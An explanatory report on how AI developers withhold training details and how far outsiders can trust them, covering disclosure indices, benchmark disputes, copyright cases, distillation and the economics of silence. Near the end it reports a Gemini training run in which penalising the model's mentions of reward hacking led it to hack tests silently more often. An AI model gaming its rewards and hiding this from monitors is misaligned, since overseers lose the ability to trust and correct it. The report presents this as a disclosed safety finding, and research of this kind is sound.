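# Secrecy about AI training, trust in developers and the race to general intelligence

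## What do AI developers keep secret about training, and what reasons do they give?

Companies that build large AI models commonly withhold information about their training practices. They may not disclose the text and images used to train a model, the computing power used, any older model that served as its teacher, the reward signals that shaped its behaviour, or the tests they used during development. Withholding this information is different from lying about it. A company that declines to name its data sources has not made a false claim, but one that names the wrong sources has. A company that promises a list and never publishes it has broken its word.

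Secrecy about training matters outside computer science because the same companies make claims, especially about safety, that outsiders cannot easily check. Several of them also say that they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that rivals are trying to build it first. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual or economically valuable work, though definitions differ. Anyone deciding whether to believe OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, or Anthropic, the maker of Claude, about the dangers of their products has to judge how much their secrecy about training should affect that decision, and whether competition between them changes the answer.

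### How a developer makes a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. It begins as a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. In pretraining, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through the network, which learns to predict the next fragment of each passage. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right fragments slightly more probable. This process takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The resulting network can continue almost any text plausibly but is not yet much use as an assistant.

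A developer can keep nearly everything about this stage secret. It can withhold which websites its crawler visited and whether their owners could opt out, how much text it licensed from publishers and at what price, and whether it used its own customers' conversations and, if so, whether it told them. It can also withhold the size and design of the network, how it filtered the text, and the training compute, which is the total number of calculations the process took.

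Fine-tuning turns the raw network into something that answers questions and follows instructions. The developer continues the training on a much smaller collection of examples, some written by contractors and some generated by other models. The facts that developers hide about this stage are often about the people who wrote the examples, such as who they are, what the company told them to write, where they live and what they earned.

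The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or a program that checks whether code runs. Its score is the reward signal. A model learns whatever earns a high score, which may not be what its developers intended, so the choice of tasks and rewards strongly influences how the finished product behaves. A developer can describe this stage briefly without disclosing any of the tasks or rewards.

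Developers can use distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, at several of these points. The Frontier Model Forum's industry brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as a cheap way of passing skills from a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student" with little loss of performance. Developers routinely distil their own models. The practice becomes adversarial when a company trains on a competitor's outputs without permission, and a company that has done this has an obvious motive to leave the teacher's name out of its documentation.

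Developers test models throughout the process of building them. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks that developers use to score and compare models. Its scores mean less if the training data included the questions or close copies of them, which is called train-test overlap. Only someone with access to the training data, usually the developer, can measure this overlap properly.

### Trust and the likelihood ratio

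Trust is an observer's willingness to rely on a developer's word or conduct. A developer is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. Observers can trust a developer too much or too little, and the practical problem is to match their trust to the developer's trustworthiness using whatever evidence is available.

The standard tool for this is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the developer is untrustworthy than if it is trustworthy. For example, an observer might start out thinking there is a 20% chance that a developer is untrustworthy, which is odds of 1 to 4. The developer then misses its promised date for publishing a description of its training data. If 60% of untrustworthy developers would miss such a date, and 20% of trustworthy ones would too because honest firms also run late, the likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3. Multiplying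 the old odds by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, so the observer should now put the chance of untrustworthiness at 3/7, or about 43%. If both kinds of developer were equally likely to miss the date, the ratio would be 1 and the estimate should stay at 20%.

The percentages are made up, but they show that judging a developer by its secrecy requires knowing how often a trustworthy developer would keep quiet, not just that an untrustworthy one would. A first step is to find out how common secrecy is.

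### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest count of what developers disclose. (A foundation model is a large model that serves as the base for many products; all the frontier models qualify.) It is the third edition of an index that researchers at Stanford and other American universities began in 2023. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a specific thing a company might disclose. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model itself and its release; and 36 cover its use and effects.

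The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest score in any edition. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, got 14 each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), they shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or their efforts to reduce those risks. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba fell in between, with an average of 36. Anthropic scored on almost every indicator where OpenAI did, and on some where OpenAI didn't. Wan and colleagues suspect that the large American companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see little to gain from a high one.

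Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use the models, and how that use affects society. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, scored zero on basic information about the model, a category that covers its size and architecture. IBM was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for an outsider to reproduce it, and the only one to let outside parties such as auditors see it. Developers disclosed more about test results, but often left out details that someone else would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed the overlap between its training and test data. This omission deserves more attention, because developers advertise benchmark scores more than any other figures, and readers need to know the overlap to interpret them.

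Developers can publish a model's weights for anyone to download and still disclose little about its training. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all publish weights, and they scored 32, 31 and 26. In a more recent count, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable "open" releases came with the account of training data that the usual definition of open source requires. Fuller disclosure is possible, since the same publication mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code together, but it is rare among the companies whose models most people use.

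The 2024 edition, about eighteen months earlier, reported an average of 58, but the two averages are only partly comparable. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025, adding topics such as train-test overlap and requiring more useful detail on existing ones, so a company that changed nothing could still have lost points. Participation also fell, from 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreeing to submit a report on their own practices in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The researchers assembled the material themselves for six companies, including Anthropic. The 2024 reports disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company, and companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 again scored considerably higher than the others, so the index partly measures companies' willingness to answer the researchers' questions.

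Still, some developers did disclose less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave figures for training compute and energy use in 2024 but withheld them in 2025, even though it finished among the top three. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, released Llama 4 without a technical report. IBM and Writer, a firm that sells AI to businesses, both improved markedly under the stricter rules. It is well established that developers disclose little, but how much disclosure has fallen is uncertain.

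No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) republished the study under the same title in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, but it is the same edition. The scores therefore describe the companies at the time of models such as OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, all of which now have successors.

### From open research to the GPT-4 report

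AI developers used to be more open. When OpenAI started as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015, it announced that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code and would share any patents. Its leaders had private reservations almost from the start. In a January 2016 email, which OpenAI published in 2024 during a dispute with Musk, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that the laboratory should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science".

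The practice changed more slowly than that email might suggest. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of malicious use, but released it that November. The 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of weights (175 billion), listed the data sources with the share of each in the training mix, and devoted a section to the overlap between the training data and the tests.

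The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, released in March 2023, ran to about a hundred pages and covered the model's exam results and risks at length, but it contained almost nothing about training. OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It said it planned to give further details to third parties who could advise on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness. Sutskever told *The Verge* that week that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so freely, and that competition was, for the time being, a more important reason for secrecy than safety.

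Other companies soon began withholding similar details. Google withheld the size and architecture of its PaLM 2 model two months later. Meta had listed the data sources for its first Llama model in February 2023, but when it released Llama 2 in July, it said only that the data came from publicly available sources.

### The reasons today

The most obvious reason for secrecy is protection from rivals. Finding out which data mixture or reward signal works can take many expensive failures, which a competitor avoids if it can read the answer in a technical report. OpenAI objects to distillation for the same reason. In a February 2026 memo to American lawmakers, it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the abilities of its models and those of other leading laboratories, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026).

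This reason is a good one for only some of the facts that developers withhold. It is hard to see how a rival could use the wages of the people who wrote the fine-tuning examples, for instance. Commercial pressure does not always lead to secrecy, either. In the 2025 index, the companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned around five times as many points as the rest for disclosures about data, computing power and other resources. However, the three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, are not competing to build the strongest model, so they had fewer secrets that a competitor would want.

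In 2026, OpenAI has explained security against misuse more fully than any other reason for secrecy. Its models work through a task in a long internal text, called their reasoning, and the company keeps the exact wording from users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) describes an organised attempt to obtain protected reasoning and explains that such material can help others reproduce a model's abilities. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. Readers have to take this accusation on trust because OpenAI gave no hard evidence for the link, as Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

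OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, makes the fuller argument and presents the problem as one of safety and national security. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises the worry that a copied model acquires skills useful to attackers as well as defenders, such as finding weaknesses in software. To support this argument, OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work, giving some a teacher's exact reasoning and others only a summary. The students given the exact reasoning did better. The company also reported that, in one of its internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

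The experiment is reasonable evidence for a narrow conclusion. If training on a model's exact reasoning works better than training on a summary, withholding that reasoning should slow down anyone who wants to copy the model, including people who would remove its safeguards. But reasoning is produced by a finished model, so the finding doesn't support secrecy about where the pretraining text came from or how much of it OpenAI licensed. The safety reason is also hard to separate from the commercial one, because withholding the reasoning hinders both criminals and competitors. According to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have both urged the US government to treat distillation by Chinese companies as a threat to national security. Both would gain commercially if it did.

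O’Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it when they leave a model to do long tasks alone, because it often gives the first sign that something is going wrong. He grants that it is not always reliable. OpenAI defends hiding the reasoning on safety grounds, but doing so removes one way for users to monitor the product.

Developers seldom cite copyright in writing as a reason for secrecy, understandably, because a company that said a list of its data sources would bring lawsuits would be hinting at what was on the list. The potential liability is large. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which authors had brought over pirated copies of their books. To satisfy several of the index's indicators, a company has to disclose its five largest sources of a given type of data, which is roughly what a plaintiff's lawyer would ask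 for. A developer that has taken legal advice may keep quiet even if it thinks it has done nothing unlawful. Of the reasons for secrecy, this one offers the least to people outside the company, because some of those denied the information may have a claim against it.

Last, documentation takes time. Data for a large model comes from many sources and many people handle it, so documenting it carefully takes staff away from other work. Wan and colleagues treat the true cost of transparency as an open question, but they found that scores depend heavily on how much effort a company makes, which is consistent with effort being part of the obstacle. Effort cannot explain why companies withhold facts they already have. Ritchie (2026) argued in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that training compute is one such fact, because developers have to calculate it for regulators anyway.

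### The promises of 2026

In September 2026 the heads of the two leading American AI laboratories both spoke in favour of openness. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC on 29 September that his company wanted "to really overcommunicate and be extremely transparent", so that people could "get a sense of where the technology is". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written earlier that month that "the public deserves to know what is going on".

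In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. He said this was necessary because, although Anthropic's reports on its models already run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) singled out that sentence as an admission that a long report can still be incomplete.

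Altman's promise was to the public and concerned the state of the technology, which a company can describe without disclosing how it trained its models. Amodei's commitment covers training, but it gives access to a small group of evaluators, and what the public learns depends on what they are free to publish. In these remarks, neither man named a specific fact about training that his company would release. When Ritchie reviewed a timeline of the leading models in early December, she found none for which the developer had published even the training compute.

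## What has come to light when developers concealed how they trained or tested models?

Some of what developers leave out of their documentation becomes public anyway, usually because someone outside the company finds a clue. The clues have been a line of fine print, an acknowledgement added to a paper, a model's internal name and, in the most expensive case, company records that authors' lawyers obtained through a lawsuit. The conduct revealed ranges from embarrassing to unlawful, and in several of these cases the most serious suspicion is still unproved.

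### Meta and the two Mavericks

On 5 April 2025 Meta released the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. Its announcement advertised Maverick's standing on LMArena, a website where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena ranks models by these votes, and Maverick had come second.

People who read Meta's documentation closely soon found that the version of Maverick Meta had entered on LMArena was not the model it had released to the public. According to the account in *The Verge*, reproduced in Tsai's *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*, Meta acknowledged in fine print that the entry was an "experimental chat version".

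LMArena said on 8 April that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (statement reprinted in Willison, 2025). LMArena changed its policies and published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests, which showed that the customising had made the experimental Maverick's answers longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). When LMArena ranked the downloadable version, it came 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. It placed below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time.

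Meta told *The Verge* that it experiments with many versions of its models and that this one was optimised for chat. In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in its entry's name. But visitors who noticed the word could not have known that the downloadable model would answer so differently. Meta had also privately tested as many as 27 models on LMArena in a single month before the launch.

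A more serious accusation circulated the same weekend. In an anonymous post in Chinese, someone who claimed to have resigned from Meta over the matter alleged that managers had wanted to mix benchmark questions into the training data. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI group, denied that the company had trained on test sets and said it would never do so. Nobody has produced evidence that he was wrong, but Meta has not published the training data that could confirm his denial.

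Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes a January 2026 *Financial Times* interview in which Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said the "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to raise its scores, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved".

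LeCun may have been referring only to the LMArena entry. If so, he confirmed something Meta had already partly admitted, and The Decoder noted that the use of different models had come out almost immediately after the release. He may instead have meant that Meta took the scores in its launch tables from several versions of Maverick and printed them under one name, which would be much worse. The quoted remarks don't show which he meant. LeCun was senior enough to know what had happened, but he was also leaving to found a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, and has long called language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence, so he had little reason to be kind to the people who built one. Neither remark supports the charge that Meta trained on test questions.

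### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, introduced the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for it, and Epoch kept the problems unpublished to keep them out of models' training data. The best models of the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, a new reasoning model, and reported a score of 25.2%. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's involvement in funding the test became public the same day.

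Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support quietly, in a sentence of thanks added to the fifth version of its paper. A month later meemi, a user of the forum LessWrong, described how Epoch had made the contributing mathematicians sign non-disclosure agreements and told them not to email the problems or write them up in online editors, to prevent leaks. But many of them did not know that an AI company was paying for the work, and meemi had heard second-hand that this company had the problems and the answers. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, identified meemi as an Epoch contractor.

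Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised in the comments below the post. He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the source of the money or OpenAI's access to the data until around the launch of o3. He confirmed that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later disclosed the terms of the agreement. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the statements and solutions of all but 50, for which it would receive only the statements. OpenAI and Epoch shared responsibility for the secrecy. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, but the agreement did not stop Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and Besiroglu admitted that Epoch had told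 only some of them.

The 50 reserved problems were the only independent check on OpenAI's score, and they were not ready in December. Besiroglu's comment read as if the reserved set already existed. At about the same time, Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit that Epoch was still developing the set and could not vouch for the 25% score until it had run its own test. He personally thought the score was legitimate.

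Meyer asked OpenAI whether it had used its access to the problems in training o3, but OpenAI did not answer. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about AGI, told Meyer's colleague that OpenAI had staged the presentation to make itself look closer to AGI than it was. Most people who discussed the case on LessWrong thought OpenAI was unlikely to have simply trained on the answers, if only because a test loses its value to the company once the model has memorised it.

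*Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* explains the main worry, which is that a developer can gain from a private test without training on it. Developers build a model by trying many variations and keeping the ones that work, and hard problems with known answers quickly show which ones do. A developer could also use the problems to check whether an automatic grader, built to score a model's reasoning step by step, can tell good mathematics from bad. A promise not to train on the problems doesn't rule out either use. One reader objected that the advantage was small, because OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write a similar set quickly. That is probably true and limits the harm, but it doesn't help the contributors who would have declined to work for OpenAI if anyone had told them it was involved.

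#### Why 25% became 10%

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch published its own results on April 18, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*, and the released model had solved only about 10% of the problems. Many readers took the difference from OpenAI's December result as proof that the company had cheated then.

Chance is a poor explanation for the difference. When a model answers a fraction *p* of *n* questions correctly, the typical chance error in its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Epoch used 290 problems and noted that OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180. If so, the chance error is about 3.2 percentage points for OpenAI's score and 1.8 for Epoch's, which combine to about 3.7 for the difference. The difference was 15 points, about four times that.

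But the two tests differed in other ways. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said during the December livestream that o3 passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that OpenAI let the model do far more calculation per problem than an ordinary customer would pay for. OpenAI had also published a lower figure, and BusinessGhana reported that Epoch's result matched that one. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a different benchmark and had tested o3 before its release, found that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and that every released version was smaller than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI, quoted by Candid.Technology, said the company had optimised the released model for cost and general usefulness. The two sets of problems may also not have been equally hard.

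Any of these could lower a score without dishonesty, and together they could plausibly explain the whole drop. The low score is also evidence against cheating, because if OpenAI had trained o3 on the solutions, the released version should have retained some of that knowledge and scored higher. This isn't conclusive, since OpenAI could have trained the two versions on different data. A better test would be to compare a model's score on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its score on the 50 whose solutions it lacked. Even that would detect only flagrant cheating, because a score of 25% on 50 problems has a chance error of about six points.

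OpenAI can fairly be blamed for letting a headline score from a costly demonstration stand for a product that would perform much worse. It also did not say which problems o3 had solved. About a quarter of FrontierMath was at the level of olympiad competitions for school students, and another quarter could take an expert weeks, so a score of 25% could reflect very different levels of ability. Posts by Glazer suggest that not all the problems o3 solved were among the easiest.

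### Anthropic and the pirate libraries

When a group of writers sued Anthropic in August 2024, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, they did not know most of what the case would uncover. Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco described the evidence from the company's own records and witnesses in a ruling of June 2025. In early 2021, one of Anthropic's co-founders downloaded Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. In June 2021 he downloaded at least five million more copies from Library Genesis, a pirate site, and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million from another, the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic could have bought many of these books, but it preferred to avoid what Dario Amodei had called a "legal/practice/business slog".

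Anthropic kept the pirated files in a central library and used parts of it to train models. It later switched to buying printed books, spending many millions of dollars, and cut them from their bindings to scan them, but it kept the pirated copies.

The company had not told the public any of this. Its March 2024 description of the Claude 3 models said they learned from a proprietary mix that included publicly available information on the internet. Few readers would have taken that phrase to include a pirate library, although one is publicly available in the literal sense that anyone can download from it.

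Alsup judged each kind of copying separately. He held that using books to train a model was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use, the exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. He compared it to a reader learning to write by studying other writers. Scanning books that Anthropic had bought was also fair use, because the company replaced paper copies it owned with digital ones. But he held that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not fair use, because it took the place of buying the books, even if Anthropic might later use some of the copies for a lawful purpose.

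That left a trial over the pirated copies. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, and hundreds of thousands of works were at issue. In September 2025 Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books, and agreed to destroy the files. It admitted no wrongdoing. The company emphasised that the court had found its training lawful and said the settlement resolved the authors' remaining claims about the past.

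Because Anthropic settled, no jury decided whether it infringed wilfully and no appeal court reviewed Alsup's distinction. The public also can't learn from his ruling which pirated books went into which version of Claude. Still, this is the best documented case, because the company was legally compelled to provide much of the evidence.

Meta faced a similar lawsuit, *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which a court unsealed internal messages in January 2025. They showed Meta's staff discussing downloads from Library Genesis and recorded that the plan had gone ahead after they took it to "MZ", apparently Zuckerberg. Meta's public account of Llama 2's data had been as vague as Anthropic's. The judge ruled that Meta's training was fair use, but stressed that the authors who sued had argued their case poorly.

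### Cursor's unnamed base model

A company can also keep quiet about whose model it started from. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company whose programming tool is popular with professional developers, launched a model called Composer 2 and presented it as its own. The announcement described Cursor's further training but did not name the underlying model. Within about a day, a user looking at the software's traffic found an internal label containing the name Kimi. Kimi K2.5 is a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which publishes the model's weights.

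A Cursor employee confirmed almost at once that Composer 2 had started from an open base model, and wrote that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into that base. A co-founder said that not mentioning the base had been a mistake. Moonshot said that Cursor had used Kimi through an authorised commercial arrangement with a hosting company, which put an end to early suggestions that Cursor had breached the licence.

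Cursor built on Kimi by further training weights that Moonshot had released to the public. This was lawful, and Cursor had not secretly distilled a rival's model. But it did not credit Kimi, and some customers would have wanted to know about the Chinese base because many American businesses have rules about Chinese software. Cursor is the only source for the one-quarter figure. Only its staff can say whether the company left the name out by oversight or because a Chinese base would have been awkward to advertise.

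### Google's late report and its later admission

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. In July 2023, it and other companies had promised the White House that they would publish one for every significant new model. According to Fortune (2025), the reports were to cover the safety tests (including tests for dangerous capabilities, where it was responsible to publish them), the model's significant limitations, its effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. Google made a similar commitment in October 2023 under a code of conduct agreed by the G7 countries.

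Google explained that the release was experimental and that it would publish a report when the model became generally available. It published a short report in mid-April, about three weeks after the release, but the first version did not cover testing by outsiders. Google also said that it had given the model to the UK's AI Security Institute only after the public could use it.

Google's defence that the model was experimental has a weak point. People could use the model whatever it was called, and a safety report is meant to inform them before or while they do. However, the 2023 promise didn't define a significant release or set a deadline, and nobody has shown that the missing test results were alarming. Google was late with a safety report it had promised, and it interpreted the promise in a way that suited it.

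Eighteen months later, Google volunteered information about a training error that no outsider was looking for. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which the company had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score by a trick, such as writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. A model often mentions the trick in its reasoning first, which warns anyone monitoring it. Penalising the mention can train the model either to give up the trick or to keep using it without writing about it.

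Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures in a short passage that Cheng (2026) brought to wider notice in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking in its reasoning became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model carried out silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also grew by 26%, the number of silent hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

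This is useful information about a training mistake, and Google could have kept it to itself. But disclosing it did Google little harm, because the run was small, was not part of any production model, and produced a result that supports Google's stated policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. The figures come from one run, so they show how strong the effect can be but not how often the mistake has happened in larger runs. An admission that cost Google sales or exposed it to a lawsuit would be stronger evidence of candour.

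### Silence, selection, broken promises and falsehood

These cases involve four kinds of conduct, and they don't deserve equal blame.

The most common form of concealment is silence. Anthropic did not mention the pirate libraries, Cursor did not mention Kimi, and OpenAI and Epoch did not mention who was paying for FrontierMath. How misleading a silence is depends on what people would otherwise assume. Nobody has a firm belief about a new model's training compute, so a company that withholds the number doesn't deceive anyone. But the FrontierMath contributors thought they were guarding the problems from AI companies, and the people who knew better did not correct them until after OpenAI announced o3. Of the silences described here that broke no law, this one misled people the most. One commenter under meemi's post called it very similar to lying. That goes a little too far, because nobody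 told the contributors that OpenAI lacked access, and one of them later wrote of having guessed from the start that OpenAI was the likely sponsor.

Selective presentation means publishing something true while leaving out or obscuring the part that would change its meaning. Meta's experimental Maverick did come second on LMArena, and o3 did pass 25%. Both companies disclosed the qualification, Meta in fine print and OpenAI in a phrase that few livestream viewers would have understood. A careful reader could have avoided being misled, which makes this conduct less serious than forging a score. But it is probably deliberate more often than silence is, because someone has to choose the flattering number.

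Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only clear case of a broken promise, though Google could dispute what the wording required. OpenAI promised verbally not to train on FrontierMath, and there is no evidence that it broke that promise. One advantage of promises is that outsiders can see when a developer misses a publication date.

None of the companies has been caught in a provably false statement about training, though Meta comes closest. Its launch tables were false if LeCun meant that it reported the scores of several models under one name, and Al-Dahle's denial was false if Meta trained on test questions, which no one has shown. But the lack of a proven lie is only weak evidence that developers tell the truth about training. To prove a lie, an outsider would usually need to see the training data or the records of how the company used it, and in *Bartz* it took a federal lawsuit to get that access.

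## Does silence about training mean that a developer has something to hide?

Silence is harder to judge than a false statement because it gives outsiders nothing to check. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news anyway. Their argument holds under certain conditions, which AI developers only partly meet, so it justifies suspicion of some silences much more than others.

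### Why silence can be bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can be vague or say nothing, but cannot lie. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said there were at least three. If he says there are "at least six", they should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Buyers should assume the worst that is consistent with what he says. Milgrom made a similar argument the same year in *Good News and Bad News*.

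The argument also works for a whole market. Suppose the quality of firms' products is spread evenly from 0 to 100, each firm can prove its own quality for free, and buyers pay whatever quality they expect. If every firm keeps quiet, buyers expect the average and pay 50. Every firm above 50 then gains by proving its quality. Once those firms have disclosed, the silent ones average 25, so buyers pay a silent firm only 25. Now the firms between 25 and 50 gain by disclosing, and the average quality of the silent firms falls to 12.5, then to 6.25. After five rounds only firms below about 3 are still silent, and the process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the very worst are.

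Grossman asked whether the law needs to force sellers to disclose, or whether a ban on lying is enough. He chose a case that favours concealment, a single seller whose customers will never return, and found that even this seller would disclose everything.

By this reasoning, readers should interpret a vague description of training data in the least flattering way. Grossman's buyer would have correctly assumed that what Anthropic described as publicly available information included pirate libraries.

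But the argument holds only if firms cannot get away with lying, disclosing and checking take almost no money or effort, and buyers know the firm has the information. Grossman illustrated the limits with a doctor. A patient can check where the doctor trained and how many malpractice suits he faces, but not that he is "the best ulcer doctor in the world", and might need four years of medical school to follow an account of his research.

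Much of what a developer could disclose about training is hard for outsiders to check. Meta denied that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions, but the denial was little evidence of innocence, because outsiders could not check it and a guilty company would have denied it too. Silence is less suspicious when an honest developer would gain little by speaking.

### When good firms stay silent

Disclosure can also be expensive. Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure to the argument in 1983. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, shows that a firm then discloses only if its quality minus that cost is at least what buyers would pay if it stayed silent.

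If disclosure costs 20 points in the example above, firms above 40 disclose and firms below 40 stay silent. A firm at exactly 40 gets 20 either way, because disclosing leaves it with 40 minus 20, and buyers pay a silent firm the average of the firms between 0 and 40. A firm at 60 discloses and keeps 40. A firm at 30 would keep only 10 if it disclosed, so it stays silent, although it is far from the worst. Silence is still a bad sign, since the silent firms average 20 and the whole market averages 50, but buyers can no longer infer that a silent firm is the worst in the market.

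Silence reveals less about a firm as the cost of disclosure rises. At a cost of 45, nine in ten firms stay silent, and they average 45, barely below the market average. At 50 or more, no firm discloses, so silence carries no information. The low scores that Wan and colleagues recorded across the industry are what one would expect if disclosure were costly for nearly every firm, but they don't prove that it is.

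The kind of cost matters as well as its size. Verrecchia's cost is the same for every firm, but competitive costs are likely to be highest for the developers with the best methods, who have the most for rivals to copy. Legal costs are higher for developers with something to hide, because a list of data sources is more dangerous to a company that used pirated books than to one that licensed everything. Legal uncertainty has made AI companies in general share less about their data, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), but fear of lawsuits should still make companies that broke the law more likely to stay silent than those that didn't.

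Outsiders often cannot tell why a developer withholds information about training. When Meta released Llama 2, it said in its FAQ that the data mixture was "intentionally withheld for competitive reasons". Writers who sued Meta alleged that the real purpose was to avoid scrutiny over copyright, according to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026). Both could be true, because a data mixture can be useful to both rivals and plaintiffs. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), which is about automated decisions such as hiring and lending, law professors Cofone and Strandburg conclude that courts and regulators shouldn't accept claims of trade secrecy at face value. They also reject the choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing, since a company can give some facts to the public and more sensitive ones to a regulator.

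A firm may also be silent because it has nothing to report. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) gives explanations for why managers withhold information that competitors could not use. In one, outsiders cannot tell whether a manager has the information, and a manager without it cannot prove that he lacks it.

Suppose disclosure is free again, but a quarter of the firms have never measured their quality. They have to stay silent, and their average quality is 50. Firms with poor results can now hide among them, so informed firms with quality below about 33 stay silent too. These informed but silent firms also make up a quarter of the market, and their average quality is about 17. A silent firm is therefore as likely to be hiding a bad result as to have no result to hide. Buyers pay about 33 for a silent firm, which overvalues the first kind and undervalues the second.

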